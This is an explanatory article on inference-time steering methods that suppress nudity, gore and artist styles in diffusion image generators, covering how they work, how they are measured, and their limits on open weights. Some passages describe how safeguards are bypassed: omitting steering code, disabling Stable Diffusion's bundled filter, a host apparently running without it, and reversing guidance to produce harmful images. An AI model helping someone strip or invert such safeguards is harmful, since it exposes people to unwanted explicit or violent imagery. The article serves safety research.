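# Inference-time steering as a safeguard for hosted and released image generators

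## What are a checkpoint, a sampling pipeline and a hosted image service?

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best known are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. They learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, so they can produce nudity, gore or passable imitations of a living artist's style. Developers and researchers have tried several ways to prevent this. One family of methods, inference-time steering, leaves the trained model unchanged and intervenes while it generates the image, so whether the steering is applied depends on who runs the code.

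A trained model is stored as a checkpoint, a file of learned numbers called weights. Using it requires a sampling pipeline, the code that loads the weights and calls the model repeatedly to turn noise into an image. In a hosted image service, a company runs both on its own machines and customers can only send requests. A company can also publish the checkpoint as open weights, which anyone can download and run.

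### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 2022 model used in most of the older experiments, follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It runs three networks in turn: a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, the text embedding. The pipeline then generates a grid of random numbers. This grid is a compressed stand-in for a picture, several times smaller in height and width. Rombach and colleagues switched to the smaller grid because repeated passes over full-size pixels took too much computing.

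Next, the denoising network takes the noisy grid, the text embedding and a number indicating how far along the process is, and returns a noise prediction, an estimate of the noise to remove. The prompt influences this prediction through cross-attention layers, which give each position in the unfinished image a weighted mix of the prompt's vectors. A region turning into a dog can therefore draw mostly on the word "dog". The pipeline subtracts a little of the predicted noise and runs the network again on the result, commonly for around 50 rounds. The decoder then expands the final grid into pixels in a single pass.

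To train the network to do this, developers add a known amount of noise to the compressed version of a real image, have the network predict that noise, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

To make images follow the prompt more closely, pipelines use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. In training, developers blank out the caption for a fraction of the examples, so that the same network also learns to predict noise with no prompt at all. At each sampling step the pipeline asks for both predictions and combines them:

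ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the unfinished image, c the text embedding and ∅ an empty prompt. The first term is the noise prediction without the prompt. The bracket is the change the prompt makes to that prediction, and the guidance scale s multiplies it. With s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values overshoot it. Suppose the network returns 0.2 for one number in the grid without the prompt and 0.3 with it. A scale of 7.5, a common setting, then gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans wrote the rule as (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, ∅), which is equivalent when s = 1 + w.

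Guidance needs two noise predictions per step, which roughly doubles the computation. It also reduces variety. When Ho and Salimans raised w from 0.1 to 4 on small ImageNet pictures, each image became a clearer example of its class, but the set as a whole matched the range of real photographs less closely. The same arithmetic can also push an image away from a concept, and safety guidance, an early form of steering, adds a term that does this for a named unwanted concept.

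Newer models use the same sampling loop with different components. FLUX.2 [dev], which the German company Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and uses a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's convolutional denoising network. Its text encoder is a language model, Mistral Small, according to a course guide from the University of Virginia. Models of this type predict a velocity, the direction in which the unfinished image should move. The same guidance formula applies, with velocities in place of noise predictions (*VSF*, 2025).

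FLUX.2 [dev] is an exception to the rule of two predictions. Its model card, which Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* page reproduces, mentions guidance distillation, which trains a model to produce the guided result in one run. With such a model, a steering method that compares predictions has to add the extra runs itself.

### Where a safeguard can sit

There are five places to intervene between the raw training pictures and the image on the screen.

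| Place | Typical safeguard | Does it travel inside a downloaded checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out unwanted pictures before training | Yes, as something the model never learned well |
| Weights | A weight edit: further training, or a formula, that suppresses a concept | Yes |
| Prompt | Refusing the request, or altering its text embedding | No, separate code |
| Sampling steps | Altering the noise prediction or the model's internal values | No, code in the pipeline |
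| Finished image | An output filter: a classifier that withholds unsafe pictures | No, a separate program |

Filtering the training data takes a lot of compute, and the model can still produce unwanted images. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers removed explicit images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran the same 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. They counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Developers combine methods partly because a model can often assemble a forbidden picture from permitted elements. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives this as a reason for filtering the data early, and the company then fine-tunes the weights in several further rounds.

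Developers can release safety code alongside a model's weights without making it part of them. The FLUX.2 [dev] repository includes filters that check inputs and outputs for sexual and copyright-infringing material. The non-commercial licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand, and Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to verify that they do. But the filters are separate programs from the checkpoint, and the denoising network computes the same image whether or not they run. The filter bundled with the first Stable Diffusion was also separate from its checkpoint.

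A hosted service can make its checks compulsory. OpenAI, in its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, describes a language-model check that refuses some requests before they reach the image model. A second model, trained to reason about content policies, then examines the text and pictures going in and the image coming out, before the user sees anything. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already has a card for version 2.6.)

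### Three kinds of user

Someone who only sends requests to a host controls the prompt, perhaps an uploaded picture, and any settings the host exposes. Black Forest Labs, for example, lets developers on its own paid interface adjust the filters for gore and some other categories. Users who only send requests cannot access the weights or the pipeline.

Someone who runs downloaded weights controls everything after the original training, including the pipeline, the guidance scale and the filters, and can change the weights themselves through further training. Users have to log in, share contact details and accept the licence to get the files from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page. However, the software company Unsloth has republished the unmodified weights under the same licence terms so that people can download them without these steps. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that if a flaw is found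 after release, nobody can withdraw every copy.

A company that hosts weights made by someone else is a mixed case. Cloudflare's *Partnering with Black Forest Labs to bring FLUX.2 [dev] to Workers AI* (2025) announced an arrangement in which Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the model and its customers send requests to it. The host has the same technical control as a private downloader, but its customers can only make requests. They therefore cannot remove a safeguard in the pipeline, though the host can switch it off. The original developer can influence that choice only through licence and contract.

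### How researchers measure removal

Most papers on the subject still use Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a test set that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023). They chose 26 keywords for seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they collected up to 250 prompts from Lexica, a search site for Stable Diffusion users' prompts. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

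Lexica compares the keyword with the images, so a prompt can enter the set without containing an offensive word. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic. When Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, their classifiers labeled 39% of the images inappropriate, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. A list of banned words would miss most of the prompts that led to these images. The 39% figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, because the collectors searched for prompts that had already produced such images.

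Two classifiers gave those verdicts, and a flag from either was enough. Q16 was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to praiseworthy. Those photographs contained almost no nudity, so the team added NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and counted only exposed genitalia. Q16 tends to flag harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly 9%, the share of images still flagged under their strongest setting. Near that level, the test can't distinguish a method that removes nearly all inappropriate content from one that leaves a few percent.

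NudeNet is the usual detector for nudity. It gives a confidence score to each body part it finds, and papers use different thresholds for that score. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed part that scores above 0.45 as nudity, which is a common threshold. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false positives.

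On newer models, false alarms can greatly inflate NudeNet's count. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested FLUX.1-dev, a predecessor of FLUX.2, on deliberately difficult prompts. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that rates pictures against a list of safety categories, rated 11.5% of the same images unsafe. The researchers found clothed people with bare shoulders, midriffs or upper chests in pictures that NudeNet still flagged after a removal method had been applied. They suspect that the more photographic skin in newer models' images triggers the detector. Part of the gap comes from different standards, since LlavaGuard does not treat bare skin on a clothed person as unsafe in itself, but a reader who saw only NudeNet's figure would badly misjudge the model.

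For this reason some recent work adds a second model to check the images. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) supplements NudeNet with a multimodal language model. *VisualErase* (2026) combines NudeNet's score with LlavaGuard's answers to two questions, using thresholds tuned on 83 labelled images. On those images the combined rule raised no false alarms and missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. The error on new images is probably somewhat higher, because the thresholds were tuned on the same 83.

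A model can also have a low flag rate because it no longer produces useful images. For example, a model that produced a grey square for every prompt would get a perfect score. Papers therefore report two more numbers, usually measured using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as prompts.

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, stands for image quality. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features, and researchers compare the mean μ and covariance Σ of those vectors for real pictures (r) and generated ones (g):

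FID = ‖μᵣ − μg‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σg − 2(ΣᵣΣg)^½)

Lower FID scores are generally better. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 14.5 on 30,000 COCO captions, but the score is sensitive to the set-up. Schramowski and colleagues published scores of 16.90 and 18.76 for the medium and maximum settings of their steering method, while Gandikota and colleagues measured 18.71 and 25.29 for the same settings. A gap of a few points between papers may therefore not reflect a real difference in quality. A lower FID also doesn't always mean a better model. One model whose weights were edited to suppress nudity scored 13.68, better than the unedited model, possibly because COCO contains no nudity and so doesn't test what the edit removed.

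Researchers use the CLIP score to estimate how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP uses two networks to map texts and images into the same space of vectors, and the score is the similarity between the prompt's vector and the picture's, so higher is better. Researchers report it on different scales. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues give 0.1592 and Farashah and colleagues give 31.51, while Schramowski and colleagues report a distance of 0.75, where lower is better.

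The CLIP score is also a coarse measure. Gandikota and colleagues found that real photographs scored 0.1561 against their own captions, slightly worse than the generated images, and that the maximum setting of safety guidance lowered the score only from 0.1592 to 0.1583. An unchanged CLIP score is therefore weak evidence that a removal method hasn't affected the rest of the model's output.

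## How does steering remove a concept while an image is being made?

Steering code can act at three points in the sampling pipeline. Embedding projection changes the prompt's vectors before they reach the network, activation steering changes values inside the network while it computes the noise prediction, and safety guidance changes that prediction after the network returns it. Each method needs a description of the unwanted concept, often only a few words, and a setting for steering strength. The methods differ most in how they decide whether the concept is present, which matters because the same code also runs on harmless prompts.

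### Negative prompts

Many pipelines accept a negative prompt, a second text listing what should stay out of the picture. The pipeline puts it where classifier-free guidance normally has the empty prompt:

ε̃ = ε(z, n) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

Here n is the text embedding of the negative prompt, and the other symbols are as before. The bracket now holds the difference between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for the unwanted concept. Negative prompting needs no extra run of the network, because one prediction replaces another. It has no separate strength setting, so raising the guidance scale s both pushes the image further from the concept and ties it more closely to the prompt.

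For two numbers in the grid, the network might return (0, 0) with an empty prompt, (1.0, 0.6) with the user's prompt and (0.2, 0.8) with a text naming the unwanted concept. Ordinary guidance with a scale of 7.5 gives (7.5, 4.5). Negative prompting gives (0.2, 0.8) + 7.5 × (0.8, −0.2) = (6.2, −0.7). The second number changes sign, which is the intended effect, since the prompt and the concept both raised it. But the first number also drops, from 7.5 to 6.2, although the concept had little effect on it.

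The rule has a more serious weakness when the prompt calls for the concept. The two predictions are then close together, so the bracket shrinks and the result moves towards ε(z, n), the noise prediction for the concept the user wanted to avoid. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call this guidance collapse in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. They show that the distance between the result and the concept's own prediction is exactly s times the gap between the two predictions, so the push weakens when it is most needed. They also found small gaps more often with prompts written to get around a safeguard than with ordinary ones.

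Their repair is to bring back the empty prompt as the starting point:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

In the example this gives (6.0, −1.5). If the two predictions coincide, the bracketed term is still zero, but the pipeline then falls back on the prediction with no prompt, which leads to an arbitrary picture rather than the concept. This method requires a third run of the network at every step. When Jain and colleagues traced the prompt "photo of a guitar" with "guitar" as the negative prompt, this version kept the guided prediction further from the concept's prediction than the standard rule did, especially in the later steps.

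Before each update, they add a step that nudges the unfinished image to reduce the gap between the two predictions, so the prompt loses its influence and the fallback takes over. A steering strength λ sets the size of the nudge, and a weight of exp(−δ²/2σ²), where δ is the gap and σ a chosen width, shrinks the nudge as the gap grows. For nudity they used λ = 1.5 and σ = 1, so the weight is about 0.61 at a gap of 1 and about 0.01 at a gap of 3. This weighting doesn't fully confine the effect to the removed concept. When the team removed one of ten kinds of object at a time, a classifier's average accuracy on images of the remaining kinds fell from 78.2% to 55.8%.

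### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2022 method by Schramowski and colleagues, already used three predictions. It corrects only some of the numbers in the grid and leaves the negative prompt free for other uses. The third prediction uses a written safety concept S, which by default is a list of 20 terms such as "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons". The *Diffusers documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for its widely used open-source library of sampling pipelines, shows this list as a line of text that anyone running the pipeline can read and edit.

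The guided prediction is the usual one with a safety term γ subtracted inside the bracket:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z, ∅)]

The bracket in the second line is the change that the safety concept makes to the unprompted prediction. The pipeline computes the factor μ, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each number in the grid. It first subtracts the concept's prediction from the prompt's to get d = ε(z, c) − ε(z, S). If d is below a threshold λ, then μ = min(1, |s_S · d|), where s_S is the safety scale. Otherwise μ = 0 and the number keeps its ordinary value.

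The same two numbers as before, with a safety scale of 1000 and a threshold of 0.01, work out as follows.

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction with the prompt | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Prediction with the safety concept | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Difference d, prompt minus concept | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Below the threshold of 0.01? | No | Yes |
| Factor μ | 0 | 1 (200, cut to 1) |
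| Safety term γ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Guided value without safety term | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Guided value with safety term | 7.5 | −1.5 |

The second number moves from 4.5 to −1.5 and the first stays where it was, whereas a negative prompt changed both.

The paper's Equation 5 and the pseudo-code in its Appendix H both give the factor as max(1, |φ|), where φ is the safety scale times the difference. But Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid damaging the image, and that a larger safety scale only increases how many values end up at 1. Both remarks fit min(1, |φ|) and contradict the printed formula. With the formula as printed, the factor for the second number would be 200 and its guided value would be −1195.5, far outside the range in which the network can produce an image.

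Five settings determine the steering strength, and Schramowski and colleagues group them into four presets from weak to maximum. They call the threshold the most important setting and recommend values between 0 and 0.03. A higher threshold extends the correction to more of the grid. At 1.0, nearly every number qualifies and nearly every factor reaches 1. The empty-prompt terms inside the bracket then cancel, and apart from momentum, the formula becomes ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, S)]. Jain and colleagues later recommended this same rule for negative prompts. Consistent with this, Schramowski and colleagues observe that their maximum preset, which uses a threshold of 1.0, often changes pictures about as much as a negative prompt does.

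The safety scale sets how small the difference between the two predictions can be before the correction weakens. At a scale of 1000, any difference larger than a thousandth gets the full factor. Below that, the factor shrinks, and it reaches zero when the predictions agree exactly. A large scale helps by leaving only a very narrow range of differences where the correction is weak or absent. The factor is clipped, so a larger scale cannot raise it above its full value.

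The warm-up setting delays the correction, usually for the first 5 to 20 of about 50 steps. During these steps, the pipeline computes the safety term but doesn't apply it. The broad composition forms in this period, so a longer warm-up keeps the layout closer to the original and limits the steering to details. Strong steering from the start could change the image completely before it contains anything to correct.

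Momentum makes up for some of that delay. The pipeline keeps a running average ν of past safety terms and adds a share of it to the current one:

γₜ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z, ∅)] + s_m · νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β_m · νₜ + (1 − β_m) · γₜ

The average also builds up during the warm-up, so a concept that has been forming since the start gets a stronger correction once steering begins. If the uncorrected term stays at 0.8, a momentum scale s_m of 0.5 gradually raises γ towards 0.8 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.6. β_m only determines how quickly γ rises. Schramowski and colleagues saw visible damage to images when s_m went above 0.5.

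The threshold test is meant to pick out the numbers through which the prompt leads towards the concept, but it does so crudely because it compares signed values. If every sign in the example is reversed, the second number has a prompt prediction of −0.6 and a concept prediction of −0.8. The prompt leads towards the concept exactly as much as before, but the difference is now +0.2, which is above the threshold, so the method makes no correction. The method therefore doesn't isolate the unwanted content number by number, but it still works because each picture consists of thousands of such numbers and the correction repeats over dozens of steps.

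Later work has tried to locate where the unwanted content appears in the image. *Detect and Guide* (2025) uses the model's attention maps to mark the region where something unsafe is forming. These maps record how strongly each part of the image responds to a word. The method then applies guidance based on Safe Latent Diffusion to that region, editing some parts more strongly than others. Detection needs an embedding optimised for each concept using about three labelled images.

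### Embedding projection

A pipeline can also change the text embedding instead of the guidance formula. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) alters only the vectors of tokens that seem to pull the prompt towards an unwanted concept. Deleting those tokens would be easier but would make the image worse, because the remaining vectors would no longer fit together as a sentence.

The method starts from a handful of phrases that describe the concept. For nudity, these include "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and the vectors become the columns of a matrix C. Every vector that one can build by adding multiples of those columns belongs to the concept subspace. The matrix

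P_C = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

projects any vector onto that subspace, which means it returns the part of the vector that lies within it. Multiplying by I − P_C, where I is the identity matrix, returns the part that lies outside.

To find trigger tokens, SAFREE next leaves out one token of the prompt at a time, averages the vectors of the others and measures the length of the part of that average outside the concept subspace. If leaving out a token moves the rest of the prompt away from the concept, that token was probably contributing to it. SAFREE flags a token when the length measured without it is more than 1% above the mean of the lengths for all the other tokens, so a token has to stand out from the rest of its own prompt. For example, if a four-token prompt gives lengths of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.05, the mean for the first three is 1.00, so the limit for the last token is 1.01 and SAFREE flags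 it. The 1% margin is a setting called α, and a larger α flags fewer tokens.

SAFREE then replaces the vector p of each flagged token:

p_new = P_I (I − P_C) p

Read from right to left, the formula removes the part of p that lies in the concept subspace, then projects the rest onto the prompt's own subspace. The averages from the token search span this second subspace, and the I in P_I stands for "input". The last projection keeps the new vector similar to those the prompt would normally produce. Unflagged tokens keep their original vectors.

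Projecting onto the prompt's subspace can restore part of the concept that the first projection removed. For instance, if the concept lies along (1, 0) and the prompt's subspace is the diagonal through (1, 1), removing the concept from (2, 2) gives (0, 2). Projecting that onto the diagonal gives (1, 1), which restores half of the concept component. A real prompt spans many more directions, but the formula still doesn't guarantee that the final vector is free of the concept.

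Yoon and colleagues compared the projection with a simpler method, replacing each flagged token's vector with an empty token's. On ordinary captions, FID was 36.5 with the projection and 37.6 with the empty vectors. FID here compares the steered images with the unsteered model's, so lower means less change. The difference is in the direction they expected, but it is small for a score this sensitive to the set-up.

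A further rule decides how many sampling steps use the altered prompt. It takes the cosine similarity between the original embedding and its projected version, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when the projection has changed a lot:

t′ = γ · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

Here γ is a fixed setting of 10, unrelated to the safety term above. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 2, and its output between 0.5 and about 0.88. So t′ always falls between 5 and 8.8, and after rounding, the pipeline uses the altered prompt for the first 5 to 9 steps and the original prompt for the rest. The rule therefore adjusts the treatment less than the word "adaptive" in the paper's title suggests. Harmless prompts are protected mostly because none of their tokens are flagged.

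Except at its maximum preset, Safe Latent Diffusion has a warm-up period that lets the composition form before the method corrects it. SAFREE instead intervenes while the composition is forming. It then returns to the original prompt, relying on the later steps to fill in an image that is already developing in a safer direction.

The text projection is the core of SAFREE, but during those early steps the method also adjusts features inside the denoising network. It computes these features with both the original and the altered prompt, then uses a Fourier transform to separate coarse structure from fine detail. It scales down any coarse component that is stronger with the altered prompt than with the original. Yoon and colleagues added this step to stop the altered prompt from smoothing away texture and to weaken the unwanted content further.

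Three choices control what SAFREE removes and how strongly. The margin α sets how readily it flags tokens, γ sets how long the altered prompt stays in use, and the chosen phrases define the concept. Yoon and colleagues kept α at 0.01 and γ at 10 throughout. The projection needs only the text embedding, so they could apply the method without retraining to the larger image models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and to two video generators.

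### Activation steering

The text embedding represents what the prompt describes, but it can't show where in the picture a concept is forming. The network's activations, the values it computes internally, carry that information. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoising network. Each layer returns one vector for every patch of the unfinished image, and the researchers found that steering these vectors was more effective than steering at the other layers they tried.

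In one method, researchers find the direction that corresponds to a concept by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man". They generate an image from each prompt and record the cross-attention outputs at every layer and sampling step. For each layer and step, they average the outputs over the image patches and all the pairs, subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1 to get a steering vector. They use 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as the cartoon dog Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity.

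During sampling, the pipeline compares the output c for each patch with the steering vector s. Their dot product ⟨s, c⟩ measures how far c extends in the concept's direction. In a picture of Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues found high values on the patches that show him and low values elsewhere. Pictures of a dog or of Pikachu gave low values everywhere. The pipeline then subtracts the concept in proportion to that amount:

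c_new = c − β ⟨s, c⟩ s

The steering strength, β, sets how much of the concept's direction the pipeline subtracts. Suppose the concept's direction is s = (1, 0) and the vector being steered is c = (3, 4). Their dot product is 3, so with β = 1 the pipeline subtracts (3, 0) and gets (0, 4), which has no component in the concept's direction. With β = 2, it subtracts (6, 0) and gets (−3, 4), so the component in that direction changes from 3 to −3.

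Gaintseva and colleagues used β = 2 in their main experiments. This setting reverses the part of the vector that represents the concept and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector keeps its length. In the example, the length stays at 5, while β = 1 would shorten it to 4. Lower settings suppressed the concept less. On the newer models SDXL and SANA, settings above 2 suppressed it more, and the images still looked good.

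However, reflection also pushes a patch towards the concept if the patch starts on the side away from it. With β = 2, for example, a patch at (−3, 4) moves to (3, 4). A clipped version of the method prevents this by subtracting only when the dot product is positive, so (−3, 4) stays as it is. On I2P, the clipped version left 7 detections of exposed body parts and the unclipped version left 12, compared with 646 for the unsteered model. Clipping helps, but most of the reduction comes from the reflection itself. The unclipped version has the advantage of being a fixed matrix multiplication, so on some models the steering can be merged into the weights.

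The proportional rule leaves unrelated parts of the picture largely unchanged, because a patch with a small dot product receives a small change. The method can also remove a concept that the prompt never names, because the dot product depends on what the network is generating rather than on the words in the prompt. For example, when the prompt was "a mouse from Disneyland", steering against Mickey still removed the character. But a single direction is a simplification. If the paired prompts also differ in lighting or pose, for instance, the average will include some of that difference, and the method will remove it along with the concept.

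### Steering with sparse features

Sparse autoencoders can also be used to find concept directions. A sparse autoencoder learns many features from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then identify which features belong to the unwanted concept. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained one autoencoder for artistic styles and one for objects, each on the output of a single cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each autoencoder learns to reconstruct a vector of 1,280 values using 20,480 possible features, of which about 32 are active at a time.

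To match features to a concept, they compare how active each feature is on images with the concept and on images without it, as a share of all feature activity:

score = μᵢ(with) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with) − μᵢ(without) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without)

Here μᵢ is the average activation of feature i at a given sampling step. Dividing by the totals keeps features that are active on nearly everything from getting a high score. Very few features pass the percentile threshold, which picks one feature per step for each style and about two, on average, for each object.

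During sampling, the pipeline passes each patch's activations through the autoencoder. Whenever a selected feature is more active than its overall average, the pipeline multiplies it by γ times its average activation on images of the concept. Because γ is negative, this reverses the feature's sign rather than setting it to zero. For example, with γ = −1 and a concept average of 1.5, an activation of 2 becomes −3. The autoencoder then converts the features back into activations, and the pipeline adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so that its errors don't degrade the picture.

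Steering strength depends on γ and the percentile threshold. A γ of −1 worked for every style, but Cywiński and Deja tuned γ separately for each object, from −1 for flames and waterfalls to −30 for cats and frogs. This range suggests that the autoencoder captures some objects much less cleanly than others.

Coverage also depends on the autoencoder's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the 50 styles in their test, steering removed those styles in 99.8% of images and the other styles in 51%. A host that wants to suppress a new concept may therefore have to retrain the autoencoder, which originally took 28 hours for objects and 59 hours for styles on one graphics card. But the autoencoder also lets a person inspect a feature before using it. For instance, the feature selected for a style called Bricks is active on brick-like patterns in the background and not on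 the object in front of them.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, place the autoencoder in the text encoder instead, so their method lies between embedding projection and activation steering. They take the values from the tenth of the encoder's twelve layers. A user names a concept in words, the autoencoder converts that text into its active features, and the pipeline adds a multiple of them to the prompt:

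x_steered = x + W_dec (λ · z_C)

In this formula, x stands for the prompt's vectors, z_C for the concept's features and W_dec for the matrix that turns features back into vectors. The steering strength λ is negative to remove a concept and positive to add it. For nudity on I2P, the researchers used λ = −0.5. Changing λ from −0.1 to −0.5 lowered the share of images with detected nudity from 2.59% to 0.36%, though they had trained the autoencoder on the same I2P prompts.

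Unlike CASteer, this formula doesn't measure how much of the concept the prompt already has, so a request for a bowl of fruit gets the same push away from nudity as a request for a nude. The effect on harmless images seems small at the strength Kim and Ghadiyaram used. In a study, 22 volunteers preferred the steered picture 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. At higher strengths, Kim and Ghadiyaram noticed unintended changes, such as a park bench changing design when they steered the weather. The simple method is also reusable, since an autoencoder trained on one text encoder can work with any image model that uses the same encoder. They also demonstrated the method on FLUX.1-dev.

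### Why steering depends on what the model has learned

All of these methods rely on the model's existing representation of the concept being removed, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style. Safe Latent Diffusion relies on the model's response to the words in the safety concept. If the model's prediction with those words were the same as its prediction without a prompt, the safety term would be zero. SAFREE relies on the text encoder placing related phrases near one another. CASteer builds its vectors from images of the concept that the model generates, so if the model couldn't generate the concept, there would be nothing to subtract.

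Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, because a model without them would be harder to steer. Developers such as Black Forest Labs do the opposite and filter their data early. So far, this conflict seems to have had little practical effect. Steering still worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering that did not extend to its text encoder. When Schramowski and colleagues applied their maximum preset, their classifiers flagged 5% of the model's images for I2P's sexual prompts, compared with 6% for version 1.4. A far more thorough filter might leave too little for steering to work, although there would also be less to suppress.

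Steering relies on the model's internal features for a concept and leaves them in place. When Cywiński and Deja gave their model an empty prompt and raised the features they had selected for removing artistic styles, the model produced images in those styles. Kim and Ghadiyaram likewise use one setting to remove a photographic style and reverse its sign to add the style. If a pipeline omits the steering code, the same prompt and starting noise produce the model's unsteered image.

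## What is left of steering when other people run the weights?

Steering is a set of instructions in the sampling pipeline, and the checkpoint works without them. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, early documentation for the Safe Latent Diffusion pipeline, describes an extension that people can also use with standard Stable Diffusion weights. This let people add steering without changing checkpoints, but it also means that the checkpoint doesn't depend on the safe pipeline.

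Whoever runs the checkpoint chooses the pipeline, and for a current model the choice is wide. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters. On the day of release, people could run it with the company's own code or with any of five software packages from other groups. Running a private pipeline no longer takes special equipment, since a compressed version works on consumer graphics cards with 8 GB of memory and takes under nine seconds per image on one mid-range card.

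Steering can't protect a released checkpoint against someone who doesn't want it, because that person can run the weights in software that leaves steering out. A method that suppresses 99% of nudity in tests then gives no more protection than one that suppresses 50%.

A developer who only wanted steering to be widely available would still need every one of those packages to support it, and the same settings would not suit every model variant. NVIDIA timed the base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein at 50 sampling steps and the faster, distilled version at 16. The medium preset of Safe Latent Diffusion starts correcting after 10 steps. That is a fifth of a 50-step run, but it leaves only 6 steps of a 16-step run, so somebody would have to retune the method for each variant.

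The exception is the version of CASteer that developers can merge into some models' weights, since it then travels with the checkpoint.

### The filter that came with Stable Diffusion

Like steering, the output filter bundled with the first Stable Diffusion in 2022 was code separate from the checkpoint. Gandikota and colleagues note that the filter was easy to disable because both the code and the weights were public.

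Schramowski and colleagues tested Lexica, the search site that supplied the I2P prompts and had recently also started to generate images. They tried examples that they knew the filter would withhold, and Lexica produced the images, apparently without restriction. They concluded that there seemed to be interest in deactivating the filter.

This check covered one site and a few examples, so it can't show how common the practice was. It is still useful because Lexica was a host. Its visitors didn't decide whether the filter was used, so even those who would have kept it went without it.

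In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues made the point more generally. They grouped output filters and safety guidance together as methods that act after training, and wrote that such methods are quick to test and deploy but easy for a user with access to the parameters to get around. They ran no experiment to support this, but it hardly needed one, because anyone who runs the weights themselves also controls the code.

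"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" argues that people who run the weights themselves can leave out inference-time steering, and uses this to motivate Erased Stable Diffusion, which changes the weights instead. According to the abstract, nobody can circumvent the edit even with access to the weights, but the body of the paper claims only that doing so is difficult. The criticism of steering would hold even if weight edits turned out to be fragile, because the downloaded file doesn't include steering.

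### Guidance in reverse

Schramowski and colleagues also warn that someone could reverse the direction of their guidance to build a model that generates mainly inappropriate content. They did not test this, but it is plausible because Kim and Ghadiyaram used a single direction both to remove a photographic style and to add it.

Publishing a guidance formula probably adds little to this risk, because nearly every pipeline already contains the same arithmetic and a person with an unrestricted model can just ask it for what they want. Publishing ready-made directions for a harmful concept would probably add more, because finding them takes work, such as training an autoencoder. A host that has found such directions for its own use has a good reason not to release them.

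The researchers were also concerned about censorship. The code that suppresses gore could also suppress political images, and a user who sees only the finished picture might never notice. They therefore urge everyone who uses the method to disclose what it suppresses. Hugging Face's version partly does this by returning the active safety concept with each image. The person running the code can read it, but a host's customers see it only if the host passes it on.

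### Whom a safe default helps

The argument so far has been about people who want unsafe pictures or don't mind them. Many people who run models at home don't want nudity or gore but get them anyway, because the model associates harmless words with such images. Steering could help these people a great deal, and they have no reason to remove it.

Schramowski and colleagues demonstrated the problem by prompting Stable Diffusion with the name of a country followed by the word "body". They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries and used NudeNet to check them for exposed genitalia. On average, 35% contained explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data was skewed in the same way, with explicit nudity in 90% of the 100 images closest to "japanese body", compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

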